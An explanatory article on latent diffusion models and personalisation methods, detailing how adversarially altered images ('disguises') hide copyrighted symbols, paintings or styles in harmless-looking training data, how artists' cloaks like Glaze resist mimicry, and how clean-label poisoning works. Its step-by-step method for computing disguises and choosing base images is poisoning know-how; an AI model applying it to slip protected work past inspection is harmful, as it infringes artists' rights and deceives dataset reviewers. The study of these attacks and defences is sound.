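# Altered Images That Hide or Protect Artwork in the Training of Text-to-Image Models

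## How a text-to-image model learns a symbol or style from a few pictures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, including copyrighted artwork. A user can later teach a trained model something new, such as a logo, a pet or one illustrator's style, often with just three to five pictures.

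An image can be altered so that people see one thing and a model learns another. This has two opposite uses. A disguise looks like a harmless picture, but a model that trains on it learns a protected symbol, painting or style. A cloak is a small change that an artist makes to a work before posting it. People still see the work, but the model is meant to learn something else or nothing usable. Both rely on the design choice not to train latent diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes the freely available Stable Diffusion, on pixels.

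### From pixels to latents and back

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the most powerful pixel-based models would take one graphics processor of the time 150 to 1,000 days. They also observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe imperceptible detail. To reduce the computation, they compressed the image first and ran the diffusion on the compressed version.

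The compression uses an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a block of numbers called the latent, z = Enc(x). The decoder turns a latent back into pixels, so that Dec(Enc(x)) looks almost the same as x. Rombach and colleagues train the pair once on a large set of images, penalising visible differences between each picture and its reconstruction. The autoencoder then stays fixed, and any number of diffusion models can reuse it.

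A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers in total. A common version of the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers (four "channels") at each remaining position, so the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

Training the diffusion model happens entirely among latents. For each training image the program computes z, picks a time step t at random, and mixes in random noise ε to get a noisy latent z_t. At a low t the latent is nearly clean, and at the highest t (1,000 in the text-to-image model of Rombach and colleagues) almost nothing but noise remains. A network then receives the noisy latent, the time step and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this loss small:

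L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

- ε is the noise that the program actually added.
- ε_θ is the network that predicts it, often called the denoiser or, after its architecture, the U-Net. θ stands for its weights.
- z_t is the latent with noise added up to time step t.
- c is the caption in numerical form, as a separate network, the text encoder, produces it.
- ‖…‖² adds up the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent.
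- E means the average over training images, captions, time steps and draws of noise.

To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure random noise and runs the denoiser many times, removing some of the predicted noise each time, with c now taken from the user's prompt. The decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single step. The encoder is therefore used only during training and the decoder only during generation. *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes this as the starting point for its work on disguises.

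The training image x affects the loss only through its latent. Two images with the same latent therefore produce the same loss and the same adjustment to the weights, however different they look, so anyone who controls an image's latent controls what the model learns from it.

### Why different pictures can share a latent

The autoencoder's training keeps ordinary photographs that look different from having the same latent. If a photograph of a bottle and a photograph of a bottle with a large letter "A" on it had the same latent, the decoder would return the same pixels for both. At least one reconstruction would then be wrong, and training penalizes wrong reconstructions. But training only covers the kinds of images in the training set, and almost every possible arrangement of pixels lies outside it.

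An image has 786,432 numbers that can each be changed slightly and independently, while its latent has only 16,384. To a first approximation, then, at least 770,048 independent directions of change to the image leave the latent unchanged. Most of them presumably affect only the fine detail that the encoder is designed to discard, so the count alone does not prove that a whole letter can be hidden this way.

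A disguise also needs the reverse property, that small changes to the pixels can move the latent a long way. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) gives a reason why this is possible in a variational autoencoder, the type Stable Diffusion uses. If the encoder adds substantial randomness to each latent, the decoder has to reconstruct each image from a small cloud of latents, which forces neighbouring latents to represent similar pictures. If the encoding is nearly free of noise, the autoencoder can reconstruct images well without meeting that condition. Rombach and colleagues wanted faithful reconstructions and gave the term that would favour noisier latents a weight of only about one millionth, which puts their autoencoder close to the vulnerable, nearly noise-free case.

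In experiments, the encoder has been easier to attack than the denoiser. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) found that small changes to an image's pixels could badly distort the decoded image. When the attack skipped the encoder and altered the latent directly, the denoiser's noise predictions stayed reasonable, even with a perturbation budget (the largest change allowed to any one number) nearly ten times as large. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) substituted altered latents for clean ones during personalisation, and again the attack lost most of its effect when it bypassed the encoder.

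*CAT* (2025) compared random noise with cloaks of the same size, computed in nine different ways, with each pixel changed by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps. All nine kinds of cloak distorted the latent more than the random noise did.

### Textual inversion

Most people who want a model to learn one symbol or style personalise a finished model rather than train one from scratch. Personalising means teaching the model a new subject or style from a few pictures. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, the method that changes the model least. A text encoder first splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and looks up each one in a table to get a list of numbers, called a vector. Textual inversion adds one new entry to that table.

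1. The user collects three to five images of the thing to learn, preferably against different backgrounds or in different poses.
2. The user invents a placeholder word, written S∗, and gives it a starting vector copied from a rough ordinary description such as "cat" or "sculpture".
3. The program picks one of the images, encodes it, adds noise at a random time step, and pairs it with a neutral prompt such as "A photo of S∗" or "A rendition of S∗".
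4. The denoiser predicts the noise, and the program computes the same loss L as in ordinary training. It then works out which small change to the vector of S∗ would lower the loss, and makes that change and no other.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, in the original experiments 5,000 times, which took about two hours on two graphics processors.

Training leaves the denoiser, the autoencoder and the rest of the text encoder unchanged. Gal and colleagues used a model with about 1.4 billion weights, and the new vector has 1,280 numbers. Afterwards S∗ works like any other word, so a user can ask for an oil painting of S∗ or for S∗ on a beach. To learn a style instead of an object, the user supplies pictures that share the style and changes the training prompt to "A painting in the style of S∗".

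The vector is too short to store the pictures. It specifies the combination of things the model can already draw that best matches them. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object in up to 30 words so that an artist could recreate it. Pictures generated from those descriptions missed details, such as colour patterns, that the single learned vector captured. Using two or three vectors per object did not improve the likeness by their measure, and it made the generated pictures follow the rest of the prompt much less closely.

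The method may miss a subject's precise shape and keep only its general character, which can limit how closely it copies. The same paper already warned that a user could train on an artist's images without consent and produce work in a similar style instead of paying for it.

Textual inversion is also a convenient way to examine what an altered picture contains. The model's weights never change, so whatever S∗ produces after training must come from the training latents together with what the model could already draw.

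### DreamBooth and LoRA

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the model itself. It also starts from three to five images, and it labels each with the same short phrase, a rare string of characters followed by an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog". The noun lets the model draw on what it has already learned about dogs, and the rare string comes to stand for this particular dog. Training then continues with the usual loss, but it adjusts the denoiser's weights and sometimes the text encoder's. With Stable Diffusion, about 1,000 steps took five minutes on one processor.

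A large model retrained on a handful of pictures of one dog gradually loses its ability to draw other dogs, and the prompt "a dog" begins to produce the one in the pictures. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues first have the original model generate around 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, then add a second term to the loss that keeps the model able to reproduce them.

DreamBooth changes much more of the model than textual inversion does, but it copies the subject more faithfully. When users compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion, they judged DreamBooth closer to the reference object in 68% of cases and textual inversion closer in 22%.

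LoRA achieves a similar result by training far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised it for language models in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r very small. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix and r = 4, training adjusts 10,240 numbers instead of 1,638,400. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can save and share the small matrices without the rest of the model. According to *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026), people now usually personalise a model by training a LoRA.

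All three methods normally do not change the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, and for open models the autoencoder's weights are public. Anyone can therefore compute, before training, the latent that the model will receive for a given image, and alter the image until it produces the latent they want.

### Disguises and cloaks

Lu and colleagues built their simplest disguise from photographs of a water bottle. They used the letter "A" to stand for a protected symbol and placed it on each photograph to make the protected image, x_c. The plain photograph was the base image, x_b. From these two they computed the disguise, x_d, which stays close to the plain photograph in pixels and to the lettered one in its latent. They ran textual inversion on four such disguises, all of which looked like bottles. When prompted with "a photo of a" followed by the placeholder, the model then drew the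 letter.

As a control, Lu and colleagues ran the same procedure on the unaltered bottle photographs and on the photographs with the letter visible. The comparison confirmed that the disguises look like the unaltered photographs but that their latents contain very different information.

A disguise hides the use of a protected image but does not protect the image itself. Its maker needs a copy of the original to compute the disguise, and wants a model to reproduce what the original shows. The maker is probably someone who wants to train a model on protected work using a training set that passes an inspection by eye. Lu and colleagues add that an AI company could also collect other people's disguises by accident and infringe without meaning to. A disguise succeeds if a person takes it for the harmless picture and a model trained on it reproduces the protected one. It is easy to meet only one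 of these conditions, either with an unaltered bottle photograph, which passes inspection, or with an open copy of the symbol, which the model can learn.

Artists apply cloaks to their own work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known cloaking tool, Glaze, with professional artists to protect individual style, which copyright generally does not cover. Before posting new work online, an illustrator can use Glaze to make a barely visible change that moves the image's latent towards that of the same scene in another style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. Visitors still see the illustration, but an imitator who downloads a set of these files, personalises a model on them and asks for a picture in the illustrator's style should get something recognisably different.

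Here too, the change must be slight enough for the artist to accept, and the imitation must fail. Shan and colleagues asked about both in surveys of more than 1,100 artists. Over 92% found the changes small enough not to harm the value of the work, and over 93% judged the protection effective. Other cloaks do not steer the model toward a different style. Park and colleagues, who tested both faces and paintings, count protection as successful when the personalised model reproduces the subject poorly, whatever it draws instead.

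Someone who disguises images for their own training run has an advantage over an artist who cloaks work, because they know which encoder the run will use and can check the result before relying on it. The artist has to post the cloaked file first, and the imitator then chooses the model, the method of personalisation and any processing of the file before training. Shan and colleagues first assumed that artist and imitator use the same encoder, reasoning that most imitators used Stable Diffusion, and later tested what happens when the encoders differ.

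## Computing a disguise from a protected image and a base image

The method for computing a disguise comes from earlier work on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" and "fish".

### Feature matching on classifiers

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses them to pick a category. Developers often reuse a network that someone else has trained, keeping its earlier layers fixed and training only the last layer on their own pictures. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on this arrangement that adds one altered picture to the training data.

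Their attacker wants the finished classifier to get one particular picture wrong, the target t, but cannot touch that picture. Instead the attacker picks a base picture b from the wrong category and computes an altered version of it, p:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

- f(x) is the list of features that the fixed layers compute for a picture x.
- ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when x has nearly the same features as the target.
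- ‖x − b‖² is small when x has nearly the same pixels as the base.
- β sets how much the pixels count relative to the features.
- "argmin over x" means the picture x that makes the whole sum smallest.

Suppose t is a fish and b is a dog. The altered picture looks like a dog, so an honest person labelling the data will call it a dog, but its features are those of the fish. To classify this picture as a dog, the last layer has to shift its boundary between dogs and fish. The real fish has almost the same features, so it tends to end up on the dog side too.

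Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 targets, retraining the last layer each time on 1,800 clean pictures and one altered one. It worked every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer, while accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2% on average. It also worked every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps. They attribute this consistent success partly to the last layer having more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, which let it fit all of them, including the altered one.

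The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network. The early layers then learned to tell the altered picture from the target, and the altered picture's features moved back among those of the base category. They needed 50 altered pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach a success rate of about 60%. Feature matching exploits flaws in the layers that compute the features, and training that changes those layers can repair the flaws. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore calls the method reliable for an attacker who knows the network.

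A latent diffusion model suits the method well, because its encoder is usually public and stays fixed.

### From features to latents

Lu and colleagues replace the classifier's fixed layers with the encoder, the target with the protected image x_c, and the base with a harmless image x_b. The calculation needs only the two images and the encoder, so it no longer needs labels.

Shafahi and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to make a classifier confuse two pictures. Lu and colleagues wanted to replace one picture with another without affecting training, which is possible if the two have the same latent.

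Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, had already altered photographs of faces so that an autoencoder would give them the latents of other faces. In one version of the attack, the altered photographs scored 0.97 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. After encoding and decoding, they scored 0.65 for similarity to the decoded target face and 0.25 to the decoded original. Kuzina and colleagues were studying what the decoder returns, while Lu and colleagues asked what a diffusion model would learn.

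Their objective has the same form as the one for classifiers:

x_d = argmin over x of α·D₁(x_b, x) + D₂(Enc(x_c), Enc(x))

D₁ measures how different the disguise looks from the base image, and D₂ measures how far the disguise's latent is from the protected image's latent. The weight α balances the two, as β did above.

D₂ is the straight-line distance, or L2 distance, between the two latents. The program squares the difference between them at each position, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

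D₁ has to stand in for a human viewer, and Lu and colleagues built it as the sum of two losses, one based on multi-scale structural similarity and the other the L1 loss. As *Learning to Generate Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2015) explains, structural similarity compares small neighbourhoods of two images for brightness, contrast and structure. The multi-scale version repeats the comparison on coarser copies of the images, but compares brightness only on the coarsest. The L1 loss is based on the absolute differences between corresponding pixels.

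The two measures are sensitive to different errors. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) reports that multi-scale structural similarity preserves contrast in fine detail but is not very sensitive to a uniform shift, so colours can turn dull or the whole picture can become brighter or darker. L1 preserves colour and brightness but does less for contrast. A disguise could have either kind of error, such as the faint outline of a letter or a tint over the whole bottle.

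Lu and colleagues also set two thresholds. A finished disguise must satisfy D₁ ≤ γ₁, so that it looks enough like the base image, and D₂ ≤ γ₂, so that its latent is close enough to the protected one. For the bottles with the hidden letter, they used γ₁ = 0.05 and γ₂ = 0.35, with distances scaled from 0 to 1, and α = 8,000. They chose the values by experiment and used different ones for whole pictures and for styles.

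The calculation runs as follows, once for each pair of protected and base images:

1. The program starts with an exact copy of the base image, so D₁ is zero and D₂ is large.
2. It computes D₁ and D₂ and forms the total αD₁ + D₂.
3. It works back through the encoder to find how a slight change to each brightness value in the picture would affect the total. This list of effects is the gradient. The program then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and leaves the encoder's weights alone.
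4. Brightness values run from 0 to 1 here, so the program resets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the picture meets both thresholds at once, or until it has done 100,000 rounds.

Computing a disguise does not use the denoiser, so it does not require training or even running an image generator. Cloaks such as Glaze solve almost the same problem with the roles of the two images exchanged, so the altered image looks like the protected image but has encoded features close to those of the other image.

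### An example with two pixels

The trade-off is easier to follow in a case small enough to solve by hand. Take images of two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and an encoder that keeps only their average:

Enc(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The base image is (0.9, 0.5), a bright pixel beside a darker one, and its latent is 0.7. The protected image is (0.4, 0.4), a uniform grey, and its latent is 0.4. D₁ and D₂ are both squared distances here to keep the arithmetic simple.

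Both pixels count equally towards the average, so the cheapest way to lower it is to darken both by the same amount, s. The pixel distance is then D₁ = 2s². The latent becomes 0.7 − s, so D₂ = (0.3 − s)². The program has to minimise

2αs² + (0.3 − s)²

and the minimum lies at s = 0.3/(1 + 2α). Three values of α give these results:

| α | Disguise | Its latent | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
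| 0.1 | (0.65, 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | about (0.606, 0.206) | about 0.406 | about 0.173 | about 0.00003 |

With α = 1, the disguise stays close to the base image, but its latent moves only a third of the way from the base image's latent to the protected image's. Lowering α to 0.01 makes the disguise's latent nearly match the protected image's, but both pixels become visibly darker than in the base image.

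Even then, the disguise does not look like the protected image. Its left pixel is still 0.4 brighter than its right one, as in the base image, whereas the protected image is uniform. This encoder discards the contrast between the pixels, so the disguise can keep the contrast of the base image and take only its average brightness from the protected one. A real image can vary in many more ways that its encoder discards.

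The step-by-step procedure reaches the same answers. D₁ is zero at the start and doesn't affect the gradient, so D₂ alone determines the first step. With a step size of 0.1, the picture moves from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.87, 0.47). As the picture gets darker, D₁'s pull back toward the starting point grows and D₂'s pull away from it weakens. With α = 1, the two pulls cancel at (0.8, 0.4).

With thresholds added, say γ₁ = 0.13 and γ₂ = 0.01, the disguise passes if s lies between 0.2 and about 0.255. With α = 1, the program settles at s = 0.1 and never reaches this range. With any other α above 0.25, it also settles too low. With α = 0.1 or α = 0.01 and small steps, the program stops when it reaches s = 0.2. These two values of α therefore give practically the same disguise, although without the stopping rule the program would settle at a different s for each.

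No value of α helps if the thresholds can't be met together. With γ₁ = 0.05, the disguise would need s below about 0.158 to look right and at least 0.2 to have the right latent. Its maker then has to loosen a threshold or start from a different base image. The choice of base image also matters with real pictures. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) heavily blurred the base image for a disguised style in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, textual inversion learned nothing useful from the result.

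The limits on brightness can also restrict the disguise. If the base image were (0.9, 0.1) and the protected latent 0.2, darkening both pixels equally would give (0.6, −0.2), but a screen can't show negative brightness. With α = 0, the program would hold the second pixel at 0 and keep darkening the first, ending at (0.4, 0). This still gives the right latent, but it is farther from the base image.

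### What α does to real images

Lu and colleagues tested α values of 0, 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 for a hidden symbol and a hidden style. They also tested the base image itself, which corresponds to an infinite α. They ignored the thresholds and ran each calculation until it settled, then trained textual inversion on the results. The α values are much larger than in the two-pixel case, presumably because the two distances are on very different scales, so comparing values is mainly useful within one experiment.

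A useful disguise needs an intermediate value of α. When α was too low, the disguise could still visibly contain the protected material, which anyone inspecting the training set would find. When α was too high, the disguise looked convincing, but its latent was too far from the protected image's latent for textual inversion to learn the hidden material reliably. Lu and colleagues judged this by eye from example pictures, so their test shows the direction of α's effect but not the success rate at any setting.

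The failure at high α is the one in the first row of the table. The failure at low α has no counterpart in the two-pixel case, where the disguise never came to look like the protected image, however small α was. The encoder probably explains the difference. Averaging discards contrast completely, so nothing in D₂ pushes the pixels towards the uniform grey of the protected image. A real encoder has to preserve what people can see, or the decoder could not restore it. Drawing a letter on the bottle is therefore an effective way to obtain the latent of a bottle with a letter on it, and the program will do so unless D₁ penalizes it enough. On this reading, D₁ both limits the size of the change and steers the program towards changes that affect the encoder strongly and a human viewer only a little.

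With α = 0 there is no visual constraint, so any two pixels that average 0.4 solve the small example perfectly, and the result depends heavily on the starting picture. Starting from the base image, the program ends at (0.6, 0.2). Starting from two black pixels, it ends at (0.4, 0.4), which is the protected image. Starting from random values such as (0.1, 0.5), it ends at (0.2, 0.6).

Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the bottle with the hidden letter. When they started from the base image without the visual constraint, the bottle remained in the background of the result. The bottle faded when they started from an image of zeros or from random noise, but the letter remained. The protected image contained both the bottle and the letter, so both had influenced the latent that the program was matching. The bottle in the earlier result must therefore have come largely from the starting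 image, while the letter came from matching the latent. This suggests that starting from the base image helps keep a disguise looking harmless, in addition to whatever D₁ contributes.

### Why mirrored images weaken a disguise

The objective matches the latents of the two pictures as given, but training programs often alter pictures at random before encoding them, to get more variety from a small set. Textual inversion flips each picture horizontally with a probability of one half, so about half of the time the model trains on the latent of a mirrored disguise, which the objective does not include.

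Mirroring the disguise would do no harm if mirroring a picture also mirrored its latent. The mirrored disguise would then have the same latent as the mirrored protected image, because the two latents matched before mirroring. Mathematicians call an encoder with this property equivariant under mirroring.

Real encoders fall short of this property for other transformations. *EQ-VAE* (Kouzelis, Kakogeorgiou et al., 2025) tested the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL with scaling and quarter-turn rotations. Pictures transformed before encoding came out well, but transforming the latent instead gave a much worse decoded picture. The paper attributes this to the networks' design, which does not guarantee the property, and to their training, which does not encourage it. *LookingGlass* (2025) reports the same kind of mismatch when latents are deformed, less marked in recent models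 such as Stable Diffusion 3 but still present. Mirroring should raise the same problem, since nothing forces an encoder's learned filters to be symmetrical.

The encoder can still process an ordinary photograph after it is mirrored, because it has learned to handle photographs facing either way. A disguise is less robust to mirroring because it depends on a fine pattern that the program computed for the encoder's filters in one orientation, and mirroring reverses that pattern.

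Suppose the two-pixel encoder is instead Enc(x) = (3x₁ + x₂)/4, which gives the left pixel three times the weight of the right one. The protected image (0.4, 0.4) still has the latent 0.4, and so does the disguise (0.3, 0.7). Mirroring leaves the protected image unchanged but turns the disguise into (0.7, 0.3), whose latent is 0.6.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect by running textual inversion on a single disguise and then on its mirror image. With a hidden symbol, the model learned something close to the intended symbol from both. With a whole hidden picture, it learned poorly from the mirror image, possibly because a whole picture has to be hidden across nearly the entire image, whereas the symbol's protected and base images differ only in the letter, so most of their latents already match.

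The remedy is to match the mirrored latents as well. Lu and colleagues added a third term to the objective, in which "flip" stands for mirroring from left to right:

x_d = argmin over x of α·D₁(x_b, x) + D₂(Enc(x_c), Enc(x)) + D₂(Enc(flip(x_c)), Enc(flip(x)))

The program now encodes the picture twice in each round, once in each orientation, and looks for pixels that give the right latent both times. In the examples Lu and colleagues show, disguises computed this way held up visibly better under mirroring, including the one that hid a whole picture.

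The extra term reduces the freedom that a disguise depends on. With two pixels, no freedom is left, because the only image that matches the protected one in both orientations under the lopsided encoder is the protected image itself, (0.4, 0.4). For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, matching two latents instead of one doubles the number of conditions to 32,768, but by the same rough count as before, that still leaves 753,664 independent ways to change the pixels.

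People who train on their own disguises could turn the mirroring off. The extra term matters more when someone else runs the training, or when the training program mirrors pictures by default and nobody checks.

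## Choosing the base image for a symbol, a picture or a style

The maker of a disguise can choose any base image, but a poor choice can make the disguise fail. Lu and colleagues hid a symbol, a whole picture and a style in three or four disguises each, then ran textual inversion on the disguises. An ordinary photograph was good enough for the symbol, but the picture and the style needed a carefully chosen base.

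| | Symbol | Picture | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected images | Four photographs of a bottle with the letter "A" added | Three of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* paintings | Three scenes in the style of *The Starry Night* |
| Base images | The same photographs without the letter | House sketches over blurred copies of the paintings | The same scenes in watercolour |
| Largest visual distance allowed, γ₁ | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
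| Largest latent distance allowed, γ₂ | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Weight on visual likeness, α | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

### A letter on a bottle

For the symbol, Lu and colleagues used the bottle photographs themselves as base images, without special preparation. Each protected image differed from its base only in the added letter, so the program had to hide only that letter.

They concluded that hiding a symbol is easy with any base image. But the maker builds the protected image out of the base, so the two pictures start out nearly identical whichever photograph the maker picks. The result shows only that an ordinary photograph can hide a small addition to itself, not that it can hide an unrelated picture.

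### A painting behind a house

The second experiment used three versions of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, painted in 1888 and 1889. They are long out of copyright, so they only stood in for protected paintings. The program had to hide a whole picture in this experiment, and Lu and colleagues report that they could not use just any image as the base.

They made each base from the painting it was meant to hide. They blurred the painting until the flowers were unrecognisable but the pattern of colours remained, then put a very simple line drawing of a house, generated by ChatGPT, on top. A person looking at the finished disguise sees a house against a blurry background. After training on three of these disguises, the model drew sunflowers, not houses, when given the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the placeholder.

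The thresholds in the table are consistent with this being a harder task. The picture had the loosest visual threshold of the three and the strictest latent one, so its disguises could differ more from their base images but had to match the protected latents more closely. However, the thresholds were chosen by trial and error, so they are a weak measure of difficulty.

When the same kind of house sketch had a plain white background, the disguises failed, and textual inversion did not reproduce the sunflowers.

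### The same scene in another style

For the style experiment, Lu and colleagues started with pictures of the riverfront in Tübingen, the Faroe Islands and the Taj Mahal. To make the protected images, they gave all three the look of *The Starry Night* using style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the colours and brushwork of another. The base images showed the same scenes as watercolours, made with a different style-transfer program. They then ran textual inversion on the disguises, which looked like watercolours, using the prompt "a painting in the style of" followed by the placeholder, and the model produced pictures in the style of *The Starry Night*.

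Since each pair showed the same scene, the program only had to hide the difference between two ways of painting it, not a building or a coastline.

Three further tests, each with a single disguise, varied the style on one side or the other:

- **A Monet as the base.** The base was Claude Monet's *San Giorgio Maggiore at Dusk*, and the protected image was the same painting redone in the style of *The Starry Night*. The disguise looked like the Monet, and the model still learned the Van Gogh style.
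- **Another hidden style.** The base was the watercolour of the Taj Mahal, and the protected image was that watercolour redone in the style of the contemporary painter Cecily Brown. The model learned Brown's style.
- **An unrelated base.** The base was a random photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the hidden style was again that of *The Starry Night*. The model learned the style only in part, and the structure of the protected image was lost.

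In the first two tests, the base and the protected image shared a scene, as in the main experiment. With the random photograph, the program had to hide the scene as well as the style. A latent does not store scene and style separately, so the program cannot match the style without also matching the scene.

### What the controls rule out

The *Sunflowers* result is open to doubt because the blurred background of the base image already contains a degraded copy of the painting. The model could perhaps have learned sunflowers from that alone.

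Lu and colleagues checked this by running textual inversion on the base images alone, with the same settings. The model did not learn the paintings from the houses on blurred backgrounds. As with the plain bottles, the watercolour bases could not explain what the model had learned from the disguises. Lu and colleagues also trained on the protected images alone to show what a model would learn from a perfect disguise.

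Two tests suggest that the disguise needs both the paintings' colours and the calculation. The disguises failed on a white background, and in the control, the colours alone were not enough to make the model draw sunflowers. Lu and colleagues went a little too far in concluding that the blurred background gives no information about the paintings, because it does carry their colours.

The starting word for textual inversion could also have revealed the hidden subject. Lu and colleagues chose a word that described the base image rather than the hidden one. They also report that changing the word made no significant difference.

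In another comparison, two disguises looked like the same watercolour of the Taj Mahal, but one hid the style of *The Starry Night* and the other hid Cecily Brown's. Textual inversion learned Van Gogh's style from the set containing the first disguise and Brown's from the set containing the second. Since the two disguises looked almost the same, their visible content can hardly explain why the model learned such different styles.

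None of these controls accounts for how much the model had already learned. It was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, which very probably included many reproductions of *Sunflowers* and *The Starry Night*. Textual inversion can only find things the model can already draw, so a fairly rough match in the latent might be enough for a famous painting. An unknown illustrator's picture would be a harder test. The Cecily Brown example comes closer to that, but her work is also widely reproduced.

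### Why shared colours and layout help

The experiments suggest that a disguise is easier to compute when the base image has similar colours to the protected image in similar places. This is an inference from a few example pictures. Lu and colleagues did not measure success rates for different kinds of base image.

The two-pixel example shows why the rule is plausible. With the thresholds γ₁ = 0.05 and γ₂ = 0.01, the base image (0.9, 0.5) could not produce a valid disguise because its average was 0.3 above the protected image's. A base image of (0.8, 0.4) has the same contrast between the pixels, but its average is only 0.2 above the protected image's. Darkening both pixels by 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.3), with D₁ = 0.02 and D₂ = 0.01, which meets both thresholds.

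For that encoder, a good base image has nearly the same average as the protected image and can have any contrast. More generally, a base should resemble the protected image in the features that affect the latent most. With a real encoder, however, a base that matched every feature the latent keeps would look like the protected image. The maker needs features that strongly affect the latent but do not let a viewer recognise the picture. Blurred patches of colour are a good candidate.

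*Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (Arias, Solà and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation, although it did not involve disguises. The study encoded 300 uniformly coloured images and found that brightness mainly affected the first two of the autoencoder's four latent channels, and hue the other two.

They then encoded 80 grey patterns and decoded them with some channels set to zero. The first channel alone recovered 72% of the structural similarity that all four channels could restore, and the fourth alone recovered 56%. The fourth channel therefore carries shape as well as colour. If a base image has the wrong colours, the program has to correct some of the numbers it also needs for hiding the shapes.

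In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in five autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much newer FLUX.2. They added the same amount to one channel at every position in the latent and decoded the result. Small additions changed only the picture's colours, while larger ones also began to change its edges and textures.

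They also approximated the networks with linear maps, in which every output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. These maps explained about 65% of the response on average. The pixel patterns that moved the latent most included differences in brightness and contrasts between opposite colours, such as red and green. If an encoder were exactly linear, the gap between two latents would depend only on the pixel differences between the two images, and a broad mismatch in colour would add a lot to it. The program could then close that gap only by visibly changing the colours.

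The linear approximation helps to explain why some base images are better than others, but not why a good one can hide so much. Santamaria and colleagues fitted it to ordinary images, so it may be of little use for understanding the unusual fine patterns that a disguise relies on.

Layout matters because D₂ compares the two latents position by position, and each position mostly describes one small region of the image. If the protected image has a patch of yellow in its top left corner, the disguise needs a matching patch there, and yellow elsewhere does not help.

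The choice of base image seems to matter less for classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues report that their attack worked with any base image, and they used one picture of a dog as the base for several different fish. Their network summarised each picture in 2,048 features, which only had to be good enough to sort pictures into categories. An encoder also has to record where everything in the picture is, which probably explains the difference.

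The effects of colour and layout cannot be separated in these experiments, because the white background removed both and the random photograph changed both, along with the subject. A blurred background was good enough for *Sunflowers*, but a heavily blurred base failed for the hidden style that Xu and colleagues tested. A cleaner experiment would keep the layout and change the colours, then do the reverse, and count how often each disguise worked.

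### Bases made from the protected image

In all the successful tests described here, the base and the protected image were related. For the symbol, the Monet and the Cecily Brown style, Lu and colleagues made the protected image from the base. For *Sunflowers* they made the base from the protected image, and for the three *Starry Night* scenes both images came from the same picture. When they later tested DreamBooth, they used noisy copies of the protected images as bases.

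The faint overlays that Shafahi and colleagues used when they retrained a whole classifier were a similar device. They blended the target t into each base picture b:

b ← γ·t + (1 − γ)·b

Here γ is the opacity of the overlay, which they set to 0.2 or 0.3. On their small pictures, a 30% overlay was often hard to recognise. The attack succeeded less often at the lower opacity and was unreliable without the overlay. They used the overlay for a different reason, to keep retraining from undoing the attack, but in both cases the attack worked better when the harmless-looking picture already contained a trace of the picture it was meant to replace.

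This limits what a disguise can look like. Someone hiding a logo can put it on any photograph and use the plain photograph as the base, but someone hiding a finished illustration can't redesign it to suit a convenient base, so they probably have to derive the base from the illustration. If they repaint it as a watercolour, the disguise will still show the original composition, and anyone who knows the original may recognise it, but a blurred copy behind a sketch reveals less.

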